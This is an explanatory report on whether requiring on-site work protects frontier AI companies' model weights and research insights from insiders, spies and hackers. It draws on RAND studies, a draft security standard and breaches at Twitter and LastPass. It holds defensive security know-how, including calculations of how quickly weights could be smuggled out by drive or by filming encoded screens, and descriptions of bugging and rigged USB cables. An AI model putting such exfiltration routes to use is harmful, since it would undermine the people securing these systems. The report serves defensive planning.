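# Does mandatory on-site work reduce insider and espionage risk compared with remote access?

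## What is an on-site-only rule, and what is it meant to protect?

An on-site-only rule confines sensitive work to premises that the employer controls and allows no remote access to the systems used for it. American intelligence agencies have long applied such rules to most of their staff. Security planners now propose the same for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, because they expect foreign states to try to steal what those companies make. One detailed plan is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of a standard by a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from the AI companies. It would disconnect the network that holds the most valuable models from the internet and put every terminal on that network inside a hardened, windowless room.

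Working on site does not prevent all leaks. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden copied secret files while at work on guarded government premises. In October 2026 an OpenAI engineer faced charges of hiding a recording device in one of the company's conference rooms, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). How much theft an on-site-only rule prevents therefore depends on which arrangement it replaces, what the thief is after and who the thief is.

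### Four ways of working

Ordinary remote work on a company laptop gives an employee much the same access at home as in the office. An engineer can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel into the company's systems, and download code to the laptop, which then holds a copy wherever the engineer takes it.

Controlled remote access also lets people work from home, but the employer manages the device, limits what anyone can copy from it and logs what they do. For example, an insurance claims handler might work on a thin client, a machine that displays the screen of a distant computer and sends back keystrokes but stores none of the data. The handler cannot save a customer's medical file to a memory stick but can still read it and photograph the screen with a phone.

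An attendance rule requires staff to come to the office but still lets them reach the systems from elsewhere. For example, a bank has an attendance rule if it requires its programmers to be in the office four days a week but expects them to log in from home when a payment system fails at night.

An on-site-only rule prevents staff from working from home. A researcher leaves her phone in a locker, passes through a badge-controlled door and works at a terminal on a network with no outside connection. If something fails at ten at night, somebody has to drive in to fix it.

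An on-site-only rule blocks remote access to a company's systems, while an attendance rule only requires staff to work in the office. People easily confuse them because both bring staff on site. Attendance lets colleagues and managers see who does the work, which helps if the worry is that a new hire is not the person on the CV. It does little about a hacker abroad who has an employee's password, because anyone on the internet can still reach the login page. An on-site-only rule closes that page to everyone outside the office, including honest staff. A company that calls everyone back for security reasons and keeps its VPN running gains some supervision but does not keep out anyone who steals a login.

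An on-site-only rule requires staff to work from secured premises, but they need not be in the same building as their colleagues. Mohr (2025), in *The Solitary Intelligence Officer*, describes three years as a senior intelligence officer in Colorado on a Washington team, and distinguishes this "secure remote work" from telework at home. Thiergart and colleagues likewise allow a company to spread its protected network over several sites, with encrypted links between them, if each site meets the full physical standard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, includes almost the same rule in its highest protection level. Staff may work only from secured company premises and cannot use a VPN to work from elsewhere.

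### Inside a SCIF

The model for such rooms is the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's facilities command, defines it as an area, room or building for storing, using, processing or discussing classified information that derives from intelligence sources, methods or analysis. Staff may not handle such information anywhere else. The vast majority of American intelligence employees work in SCIFs, Federal News Network reports. Builders follow acoustic specifications, usually leave out windows and sometimes line the walls with metal foil to block radio signals, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances. Staff leave their phones in the car or a locker and remove smartwatches and earbuds, which makes them hard to reach at their desks. ClearanceJobs warns that even a broken gadget or a bag with a built-in USB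 port must stay outside. In a 2023 white paper, *Reimagining the SCIF Life*, INSA, an association of intelligence professionals, asks for enough internet access to read messages from doctors, schools and daycare, and for phone lockers that staff can get to during breaks. It sees such comforts as a way to keep younger staff from leaving.

Thiergart and colleagues adopt much of the SCIF building standard for what they call Red Zones. They add interlocking doors at every entrance, forbid wireless equipment and require two authorised people to be present at all times. The company's own security chief could certify the rooms. They think how much of the standard a company should apply depends on whether it wants to protect only its model files or also its research ideas.

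### Weights and insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) estimated that a frontier model needs terabytes of storage and expected that to grow. Weights are worth stealing because the expensive work of training is already done. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, both from 2023, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per roughly 750 words.

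A competitor with a stolen copy avoids that expense. A state may care more about what it can do with the model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, said that the thief also escapes the developer's safeguards, because nobody monitors a copy that runs on the thief's own machines and further training can remove the limits that the developer trained in. Thiergart and colleagues expect the motive to grow as models learn to do AI research. Such a model is valuable inside the company because it speeds up development of the next one, which gives a rival state good reason to steal it.

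Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how behind a model, including ways to structure it, choose and clean its training data, and run it efficiently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is a reduction by a factor of nearly three each year. A state that cannot buy enough advanced chips could make up part of the shortfall with stolen methods, and a competitor could apply a stolen method to every model it trains afterward. Using the method takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but a thief who lacks them can still sell it to someone who has them.

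Weights and insights differ most in how easily they spread. Weights can sit on a few guarded servers, and most of the staff who use them never need to read the whole file. Insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design underlying today's language models. It changed the field and was simple enough for someone to give away at a party. They found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. An on-site-only rule can help to keep weights in a building, but it can't stop researchers from leaving with what they know.

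### Who does the stealing

An insider is someone with authorised access who causes harm with it. Malicious insiders do so deliberately. Examples listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include two American officials, Robert Hanssen, who acted for money, and Ana Montes, who acted out of political conviction. Others act out of resentment or to gain an advantage in their next job.

Careless or coerced insiders do harm without having set out to. A careless insider may just talk about work at a conference dinner, where a skilled questioner can draw out a secret by steering a friendly conversation, which intelligence officers call elicitation. Coercion can start when an adversary persuades someone to commit a minor breach, then tells them it was a serious offence and threatens to report it unless they keep cooperating.

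A false-identity hire gets a job under an invented or borrowed name to gain access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a slower method, candidate placement, in which an adversary trains its own agent to become a strong applicant for a sensitive role. The agent may apply under a real name with genuine qualifications, in which case an identity check would reveal nothing wrong.

An outsider has no authorised access and uses someone else's, by stealing an employee's login or taking over an employee's device. This can take very little skill. RAND's researchers cite a count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, contained unprotected passwords or keys. Real operations also combine methods, as when an outsider pays an insider for a password.

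The 32 experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 report generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Participants at the workshop behind the 2026 study consistently ranked human spying, together with employees' loose talk, as their highest concern. Both findings are expert judgements rather than counts of thefts.

Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of why trusting employees is not enough. If 50 employees can read the full weights, the company is 98% sure of each, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or about 36%. That leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98% figure is only an illustration, and colleagues may well influence one another. An on-site-only rule does not by itself reduce the number of employees with access, so it helps against insiders only if it makes them less willing to steal the weights or less able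 to get them out.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

RAND grades attacks by operational capacity (OC), which combines the people, time, money and prior access available to an operation. Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it.

| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
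| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, including human spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
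| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The levels describe operations, so one state can run operations at several levels. RAND's researchers estimate that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The OC3 category oddly includes both a disgruntled researcher with no budget and a criminal syndicate. They are grouped together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. The OC3 label can mislead when an insider works for a foreign intelligence service. OC4 and OC5 operations routinely use bribery, extortion and planted applicants, so a company may face an employee with a state's money and training behind them.

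RAND matches each level of attacker with a level of protection. A system at security level 3 can likely stop OC3 attackers, and one at level 4 can likely stop most OC4 operations. RAND claims only that a system at level 5, the "SL5" in the title of the task force's standard, could plausibly stop most OC5 operations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the scheme to research ideas as insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each of which includes all the measures of the level below. A company may choose different levels for its two assets, such as level 4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ban remote work outright only at ISL5, where the opponent is a leading state pursuing a top priority, and not at ISL3, which they designed with the disgruntled employee in mind.

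## How does working on site make theft harder, and how can it make theft easier?

An on-site-only rule makes theft harder mainly by cutting the remote connection and letting the employer control what people carry in and out. But it also gathers researchers, equipment and conversations in one building, which gives a thief who gets inside more to steal. A rule that only requires attendance gathers the same people but keeps the remote connection, so it has most of the drawbacks with fewer of the benefits.

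### Cutting the remote connection

Without a remote connection, a stolen password works only at a terminal inside the building. An outsider with the password must get in, recruit someone who works there or smuggle in malicious software, and each is harder than logging in from abroad and carries a higher risk of arrest.

Protection against login theft is a real gain from on-site work because such theft takes little skill. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exploiting exposed passwords and social engineering (tricking staff into helping) as feasible even for OC1 amateurs. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, does not solve the problem, because slightly more advanced tricks defeat the most common versions. The breach of LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, started on an employee's personal computer. The attackers used a flaw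 in a media program for which a fix had been available for more than two years, according to RAND.

Even with the VPN closed, office computers may fetch software updates or browse the web, and attackers can use those connections. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service hid an entry point in updates to a widely used program. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations installed the entry point and that the group then planted spying software in more than 200 of them. The spying software contacted the group's servers from inside each network to collect instructions, so the group did not need an employee's VPN login.

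A company can cut that route only by disconnecting the network from the internet, and even then some attacks get through. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the security company ESET, which counted 17 families of malicious software that used USB devices to reach disconnected networks over 15 years.

Working on site also replaces the home router with a network that the employer runs. A VPN encrypts traffic passing through a home router, so a hacker who controls the router cannot simply read it. But the hacker can still attack the laptop over the home network, which it shares with devices such as televisions and doorbells. On its own premises a company can choose the equipment, separate sensitive systems from the rest and look for unauthorized devices. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban Wi-Fi wherever staff handle insights. Office Wi-Fi can be vulnerable too; in 2024 researchers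 found flaws in one manufacturer's access points that could have let anyone nearby run code on them. Even a well-run network does little to prevent theft by employees who already have permission to read the files.

### Devices, phones and bags

Employers can lock down a laptop wherever it is. The ISL3 controls from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include banning personal devices for AI research, disabling unused ports, forbidding memory sticks, and restricting copying and screen capture, none of which requires an office. On-site work also lets employers keep the laptop in the building, so nobody can steal it on a train, capable attackers can't tamper with it in a hotel room, and border officials can't get into it under the pretext of a security inspection, as happens in some countries. Security staff can also take apart a machine kept on site to look for hidden radios or keyloggers, which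 record what someone types.

For model weights, custody of laptops matters only if the weights are stored on them. In a conference talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops. RAND would forbid this at security level 2, which allows weights to be stored only on servers. Moving the weights to a server removes the risk from a stolen laptop without requiring employees to work on site.

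An employer can enforce a phone ban only on its own premises. A ban stops staff from photographing their screens and removes a microphone that someone else may control. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about research in which malware on a phone lying on a desk worked out a password from the sound of someone typing it into a nearby computer. At ISL4, staff working on insights leave phones, watches and all other personal electronics outside the secure area. A phone ban does not stop them from remembering what they read or copying it onto paper.

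Exit screening is meant to catch paper and storage devices. Guards may inspect bags and clothing or send people through detectors. One working arrangement that RAND suggests for researchers depends on such checks. Engineers may run any code on the weights in a room with no network or working external connections, as long as no storage device enters or leaves. The arrangement assumes that people cannot carry much data in their heads or on paper, which is a safe assumption for weights but a poor one for insights. A memory card about the size of a fingernail can already hold a terabyte, and RAND warns that it may get harder to be sure that nobody is carrying digital equipment.

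### Knowing and seeing who does the work

A remote login shows that someone has the right password and device, but not who is at the keyboard. A false-identity hire can pass both to an accomplice, or do the whole job from a country the employer never suspects. In an office, the person who turns up each day has to look like the person who came to the interview. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add biometric checks at ISL4 to record who entered the company's most sensitive rooms and when. Neither measure catches a planted candidate who uses their real name.

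Colleagues provide a looser check. An employee who gets a strange request by email can ask the person at the next desk whether they sent it, which protects honest staff from their own mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that remote work makes such checks less common. Working together can also deter dishonest staff, since somebody who photographs one screen after another in a shared room will have to explain it. Colleagues sometimes notice and report worrying behaviour, but they cannot easily see what someone is copying, because a malicious download looks much like ordinary work. At its top security level, RAND therefore requires supervision of everyone with physical access to the weights, but few offices have anything like that.

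### Which rule helps against whom

The table shows which rule, if any, makes each protection useful against each of the four kinds of attacker. "Attendance" means an attendance rule already helps, and an on-site-only rule helps at least as much. "On-site-only" means the protection helps only when the remote connection is removed. "Neither" means the protection does little against that attacker under either rule.

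| Protection | Malicious insider | Careless or coerced insider | False-identity hire | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remote connection | On-site-only | On-site-only | On-site-only | On-site-only |
| Employer's devices and ports, kept on the premises | On-site-only | On-site-only | On-site-only | On-site-only |
| Phone and camera ban | On-site-only | On-site-only | On-site-only | On-site-only |
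| Exit screening | On-site-only | On-site-only | On-site-only | Neither |
| Known network instead of a home router | Neither | On-site-only | Neither | On-site-only |
| Proof of who is at the keyboard | Neither | Neither | Attendance | On-site-only |
| Being seen by colleagues | Attendance | Attendance | Attendance | Attendance |

Phone bans and exit screening count as on-site-only because people can avoid them under an attendance rule that still allows remote access. An engineer whose bag is searched at the office on Tuesday can open a work file at home on Wednesday and photograph it. Similarly, checking faces at the office door does not stop an outsider from logging in from abroad with an employee's password. Attendance helps with only one entry under "Outsider", because a colleague at the next desk can say that she never sent an email that appears to come from her.

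An attendance rule therefore mostly protects against people hired under false identities, though it also somewhat deters malicious insiders. Even where the table shows a benefit, the protection may only slow an attacker down. For example, exit screening is more likely to find a hard drive than a folded sheet of paper.

### What the building gives a thief

People inside a building can tamper with its machines or steal them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe attackers who posed as janitors to install keyloggers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. They also cite a shipyard contractor who went to prison in 2024 for stealing almost $600,000 worth of computer equipment, including hard drives, from the US Navy.

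An attacker may not have to stay in the building. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 with a hidden chip that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. He was sure that if someone left one on a technology company's cable shelf, an employee would plug it in. Rodriguez said she would use a cable she found in a hallway and had probably done so already. Staff trust such a cable because it is in the office. Disabling or restricting USB ports helps, but only if the company does so on every machine.

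Rooms are a bigger problem for insights, because a recorder in the right room picks up ideas as people explain them. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside. The device had no power source and worked when someone outside beamed radio waves at it. The Americans did not find it until 1952. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in East Timor and bugged the cabinet room during negotiations over oil. Prosecutors now allege something similar at OpenAI, on a smaller scale. Conference rooms also contain microphones and cameras that the company installed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite flaws that could have let attackers use a common brand of touch panel for covert monitoring. They also cite a 2021 breach in which attackers watched through the security cameras of Verkada's customers.

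Some eavesdropping methods work from outside the building. One commercial directional microphone has a range of 150 metres, and in 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects such as a chip bag, which vibrated slightly as people spoke. An attacker who knows where sensitive meetings take place can choose a nearby spot from which to listen or film. For ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose blocking the view into sensitive rooms and requiring staff to clear desks and whiteboards. For ISL4, they add sound-masking on windows and soundproof rooms for the most sensitive conversations.

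A person in an office can obtain sensitive information just by looking around. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which friendly hackers tried to do this at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and 49% of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The experiment shows how exposed a typical workplace is to someone who is already close to the desks, but not how often real spies do this or whether a home would be safer.

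Trust among colleagues makes all of this easier. RAND cites a survey in which 57% of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes. At home a family member might see such a note, but in an office every colleague, cleaner and visitor who passes the desk can read it. Colleagues also discuss their work over lunch. Researchers tend to welcome technical questions, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note, so a stranger can use such questions to elicit information. A malicious colleague can do the same every day, with less need for a cover story. From ISL2 upward, a company should share sensitive research only with those who need it, which is hard when teams sit side by side. An on-site-only rule could make staff less careful if they assume that everyone inside is safe to talk to.

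Putting many valuable people and assets in one place also lets a thief gain more from a single success. One bug in the room where a company holds its research reviews might capture the work of every team. A recruiter for a foreign intelligence service can look for employees in nearby cafés. At the extreme, soldiers can seize the site, as they did with data centres across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. To limit the damage from one breach, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would divide insights into compartments. At ISL5, people in the most sensitive compartments would normally work in only one.

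The staff and the weights need not be in the same building, though. Thiergart thought it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to the desert to work beside the data centres. An on-site-only rule will therefore often mean a guarded office in a city and a guarded data centre far away. The company has to protect both buildings and the link between them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that some experts with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. A company that brings everyone into an ordinary open-plan office takes on the risks of people working close together without these defences. The move may still be worthwhile as protection against a hacker abroad, but if there is a spy on the staff, it may create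 as much risk as it removes.

### Homes, hotels and shared offices

Letting people work elsewhere moves the risks of being overheard or watched to places that the employer controls less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that working at home, in coworking spaces, at conference venues and while travelling adds exposure to shoulder surfing, in which someone reads a screen over the user's shoulder. It also exposes devices and storage to theft or tampering in places with weaker locks and no guards.

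Their list of attack methods combines 38 from the earlier work on weights with six added specifically for insights. Five of the six depend on what people see, hear or remember: shoulder surfing, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, elicitation and the knowledge of former employees. An on-site-only rule helps with shoulder surfing in cafés and on trains, but it does nothing about what former employees remember and very little about a skilled questioner at a party. Surveillance inside the building may become more rewarding, because more of the important conversations happen there.

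At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow staff to connect remotely, but only from a few approved, fixed office locations that meet rules on physical security, connections and monitoring. Staff may not work on insights while travelling or from a coworking desk, even where they could technically connect through the VPN. This removes most of the exposure in public places without requiring everyone to work in one building, but it also rules out working from home.

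At ISL5 the restrictions also apply outside the office. Staff must not discuss insights outside approved areas, even in private conversation, and the company may require them to live on site or next door.

### Why size separates weights from insights

If a model's weights consist of one trillion numbers, or parameters, each stored in one byte, the file is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that sends 100 million bits a second needs about 22 hours to move it.

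Now suppose the thief has to photograph the weights from a screen. Programmers usually display raw data in hexadecimal, which uses two characters per byte, so the file would be two trillion characters long. At 5,000 characters a screen, that is 400 million screens. Photographing one every second without stopping would take nearly 13 years.

A thief can reduce the amount of data they need to steal. RAND notes that models still perform decently when each parameter takes only four bits, which halves the file in this example. Many models also use a design called mixture of experts, which divides parts of the network into specialised sections, and RAND thinks even a quarter of such a model might give a thief dangerous capabilities.

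| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Screenfuls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, one byte per parameter | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 400 million |
| Four-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 200 million |
| A quarter of the four-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | Under 3 hours | 50 million |
| A training technique that fits on one screen | 5 kilobytes | Less than a thousandth of a second | 1 |

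Photographing even the smallest of the three weight files would take 19 months at one screen a second, while copying it over the network takes an afternoon. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second could copy the full terabyte in about 17 minutes. Blocked ports, searches at the exit, and egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a network, therefore matter a great deal for protecting weights.

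A determined insider could copy the weights faster than by photographing text, using a program that turns the file into a rapid series of dense patterns, similar to QR codes, for a camera to film. If each pattern held 50 kilobytes and the camera captured ten a second, the full terabyte would take about 23 days of continuous filming. The thief would need permission to read the raw weights, a way to run the program and a screen that nobody else looked at for three weeks. From security level 3, RAND would let staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, so most staff could not start copying this way. If a company gives people at home unrestricted access to the raw file, filming the screen becomes a more serious threat, but so do much faster ways of copying the file.

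In practice, a thief has to take weights out over a network or on a storage device, so someone who photographs a screen at home poses little threat to them. A company can guard both routes, and it can guard the network without requiring everyone to work on site.

The same person is a serious threat to insights. Thiergart called them much harder to secure than weights, because a secret can be a couple of lines of code. Limits on data volume will not catch something that small, and a thin client still has to display it for the researcher to work on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term low-bandwidth channels for talk, screens and other routes that carry little data. Watching or listening to staff can be enough to steal an insight, but it is only a step towards the much more complicated theft of weights. An on-site-only rule with a phone ban stops researchers from photographing the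 screen, which an employer cannot reliably do in their homes, but they can still memorise what it shows.

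## How much espionage depends on remote access?

The best evidence for an on-site-only rule comes from intruders who never came on site. Some were outsiders who had an employee's login or controlled an employee's computer. Others were hired under false identities and worked from abroad while the employer thought they lived in the same country. Both groups needed a remote connection. An attendance rule would have kept out most of the false-identity hires but few of the outsiders.

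### The 2020 Twitter takeover

In July 2020 a 17-year-old and his accomplices took over well-known Twitter accounts and used them to promise followers double any bitcoin they sent. The group reached more than 100 high-profile accounts, including those of Joe Biden and Jeff Bezos, and made about $118,000, according to CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures*. *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, summarizes the findings of an investigation by New York's Department of Financial Services, including how the group got in.

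The hackers began by working out who did what at Twitter. They then phoned employees, posing as the IT help desk calling about VPN problems, and sent them to a copy of Twitter's VPN login page at a similar web address. While an employee typed a password into the copy, the hackers typed it into the real page. That triggered a confirmation request on the employee's phone, and some employees approved it. Once inside, the hackers targeted colleagues who had the internal tools for controlling accounts.

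The department found that the hackers had directly exploited Twitter's move to remote work. All staff began working from home in March 2020, which strained the company's systems. Employees often had trouble with the VPN, so a call about it seemed routine. Twitter had added no significant safeguards for remote staff since then, and it had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019. The department attributed the hackers' success largely to such weaknesses, so its report is stronger evidence against badly protected remote work than against remote work in general.

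If Twitter had required staff to come to the office but kept the VPN for evenings and emergencies, employees would have had less trouble with the VPN, and anyone who got an odd call could have walked over to the IT team to ask about it. But the hackers needed to fool only a few people, and the stolen passwords would still have worked. If Twitter had banned remote access entirely, there would have been no VPN page to type those passwords into. The hackers would have had to persuade an employee to change the accounts for them, or to install a program that let them control an office computer over the internet.

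They wanted bitcoin, but a spy could have used the same access to read private messages or internal documents. The department warned that a similar attack by people with more resources could do far greater damage.

### The 2022 LastPass breach

LastPass stores its customers' passwords in encrypted vaults. In 2022 attackers copied a backup database with details of about 1.6 million British customers, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, later fined the company £1.2 million. RAND cites the flawed media program on an employee's own computer, but the attackers also broke in separately through a company laptop and needed what they took from both machines, according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025).

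The laptop belonged to a software developer. The attackers waited until he had logged in with a second proof of identity, then used his access to enter the systems where LastPass writes its code. They copied 14 of about 200 code repositories, which included an encrypted copy of the key to the backup database. LastPass noticed the intrusion on 11 August. It thought the database was still safe because only four senior engineers could decrypt the key.

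On 12 August attackers got into the home computer of one of those four engineers through Plex, a film-streaming program. They installed a keylogger, which recorded the master password to the engineer's work vault. They got past the second login check with a file from the computer that marked it as a trusted device. The vault contained the decryption key and a key to the company's cloud storage. LastPass replaced its storage keys between 16 and 18 August, but the attackers exported the vault's contents on 20 August and kept copying data until 22 September. The ICO could not confirm that the same people carried out both break-ins.

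LastPass said the attackers targeted the engineer because of the security controls around its own data centres, Computer Weekly reported. If so, good security on the premises led them to attack through an employee's home instead.

An attendance rule would not have helped, because the engineer's home computer could have opened the work vault even if the engineer had worked in the office every day. Shutting the VPN would not have helped either. Staff needed a company laptop, the company VPN and a second proof of identity to reach the internal network from outside, but the attackers avoided all three because the vault could be opened over the ordinary internet from any device.

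To stop the theft, an on-site-only rule would have had to block connections to both the vault and the cloud storage from outside company premises. The recorded password would then have been useless to someone abroad. It is less clear whether the rule would have prevented the laptop break-in, since investigators never found out how the attackers got in. LastPass could instead have restricted the vaults to company devices. The ICO judged that this would have greatly reduced the risk, though not to zero, because the developer's laptop, which the attackers broke into, was also a company device.

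The database is a fair comparison for model weights. It was a large file in cloud storage, only a few people held the keys, and the attackers spent about a month copying it. Automated warnings went out in October to a mailing list made up almost entirely of staff from a sister company, and LastPass's security team did not hear of them until 2 November. The attackers used the company laptop to get the code and technical documents, which were closer to algorithmic insights.

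### How often break-ins start with a login

Two annual reports count how intruders first get in. Verizon, the American telecoms company, pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensic firms. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that intruders first got in through stolen or misused logins in 13% of breaches and through flaws in software or equipment in 31%. Both figures are shares of 19,905 confirmed breaches, a total that excludes those Verizon attributes to error or to misuse of access.

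Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the cases that Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigated in 2025. SecurityWeek reports that attackers first got in with stolen logins in 9% of them. That figure is a share of only the investigations in which Mandiant could identify an entry point, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

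| How intruders first got in | Verizon | Mandiant | What an on-site-only rule would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in software or equipment | 31% | 32% | Removes VPN servers as a target, but not other systems connected to the internet |
| Stolen logins | 13% | 9% | Makes them useless from outside, if it covers every sensitive system |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% by email, 11% by phone | Protects against stolen passwords, but not against malicious attachments |
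| Pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story to win trust | 6% | No separate figure | Protects unless the employee does what the attacker wants |
| An earlier break-in | No separate figure | 10% | Depends on how the earlier break-in happened |

Phone calls like those to Twitter's staff are now the second most common way attackers get in among Mandiant's cases. They are the most common way in break-ins to cloud systems, at 23%, according to Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026). Companies' tests of their own staff show why attackers have turned to the phone. In Verizon's data on these tests, the typical success rate was 40% higher by voice and text message than by email.

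Attackers can also get in through the remote-access equipment itself. A VPN server has to be exposed to the internet so that staff can reach it, and a flaw in it may let an attacker in without a password. In the 2025 edition of Verizon's report, VPNs and other equipment at the edge of a network made up 22% of the targets in attacks that exploited flaws, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ASIS International.

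If the 22% share still held in the 2026 data, attacks on edge equipment would account for about 7% of breaches (0.22 × 31%). Adding the 13% that began with stolen logins gives a rough estimate of 20%, so removing remote access might have blocked the first step in about one breach in five. The true share could be lower, because some of the logins were probably for public websites and some of the equipment was probably firewalls that a company needs anyway. It could also be higher, because some phishing is meant to collect passwords for remote access.

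Stolen logins played a part, either in the initial break-in or later, in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 data, according to Passwork, which sells password software. An on-site-only rule would not prevent all use of stolen logins, since an attacker already inside the network can use a colleague's password there.

Logins are cheap too. Criminals collect them with infostealers (programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer), and brokers resell them. According to SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report*, an ordinary account costs around $700, an administrator's costs around $1,300, and VPN logins make up 44% of what the brokers offer. Even an amateur at OC1 on RAND's scale, with $1,000 to spend, could afford an ordinary account. A login to a leading AI company would presumably cost much more, if one were for sale at all.

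### Why the breach figures say little about spies

Most of the intruders in these reports were criminals after money. Verizon found an espionage motive in 15% of breaches at manufacturers and 3% at financial companies. The figures for entry points do not separate spies from criminals, and spies may choose different methods. A criminal can move on from a well-defended company, but an intelligence service that wants a particular model has to get into the company that built it.

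Leaving misuse out of the denominator matters even more. An engineer who copies files that his job allows him to open does not count towards the 19,905 breaches. In its separate breakdown of all breaches, Verizon classes only 3% as privilege misuse, which mostly means insiders abusing the access they have. That figure may be too low, because a company is less likely to notice a trusted employee opening files than a gang demanding a ransom. Readers therefore cannot tell from these reports what share of espionage depends on remote access.

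Even when investigators find a spy, detection is slow. Copying the weights can take less than a day, but Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, and for a median of 122 days in espionage cases.

The breach figures were also collected while most companies allowed remote access. If an AI company ended it, some attackers would give up and others would try a different route, as the LastPass attackers apparently did when they switched from the data centres to an engineer's home. A foreign intelligence service has many other routes, far more than a teenager who tricks employees over the phone.

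An on-site-only rule is therefore most reliable against weak attackers, yet Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reserve it for defence against leading states. That makes sense if a company can stop most weak attackers with cheaper measures that let staff keep working from home. Those measures may fail against a leading state, which would make ending remote access more valuable, even though the state has other ways in.

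### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea earns money by getting programmers hired under false identities. A skilled programmer, often based in China or Russia, applies for a remote job under a stolen or borrowed American identity and interviews by video. The employer sends a laptop to the address the programmer gives as home, where an accomplice lives and keeps several such laptops running in what investigators call a laptop farm. The programmer controls the laptop from abroad, but the employer sees an American internet address. Most of the wages go to the North Korean state.

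Good work does not rule out a false identity. Nisos' *The 2026 DBIR Has a Section Every Company Should Read* (2026) warns that some workers who use false identities are among their employers' top performers. A suspected North Korean also applied for a job at Nisos, which investigates employment fraud.

In June 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies and brought in over $5 million. In July 2025 a court sentenced Christina Chapman, who ran a laptop farm from her home in Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison. The workers she helped got jobs at 309 US companies, and the scheme earned more than $17 million. These figures cover only the networks that investigators have found.

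These workers mainly want wages, but the job also gives them access to company secrets. Workers in the network that used 80 stolen identities accessed files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, including technical data covered by American arms-export controls. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some workers had copied their employers' code, which can contain algorithmic insights, and demanded money to keep it private. A programmer could steal model weights only if the job came with access to them or he could gain it from inside the network.

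Mandiant's median time to discovery was 122 days for North Korean worker cases, the same as for espionage. During that time, the worker has a genuine account and an approved laptop, so a security team looking for stolen passwords would find nothing wrong.

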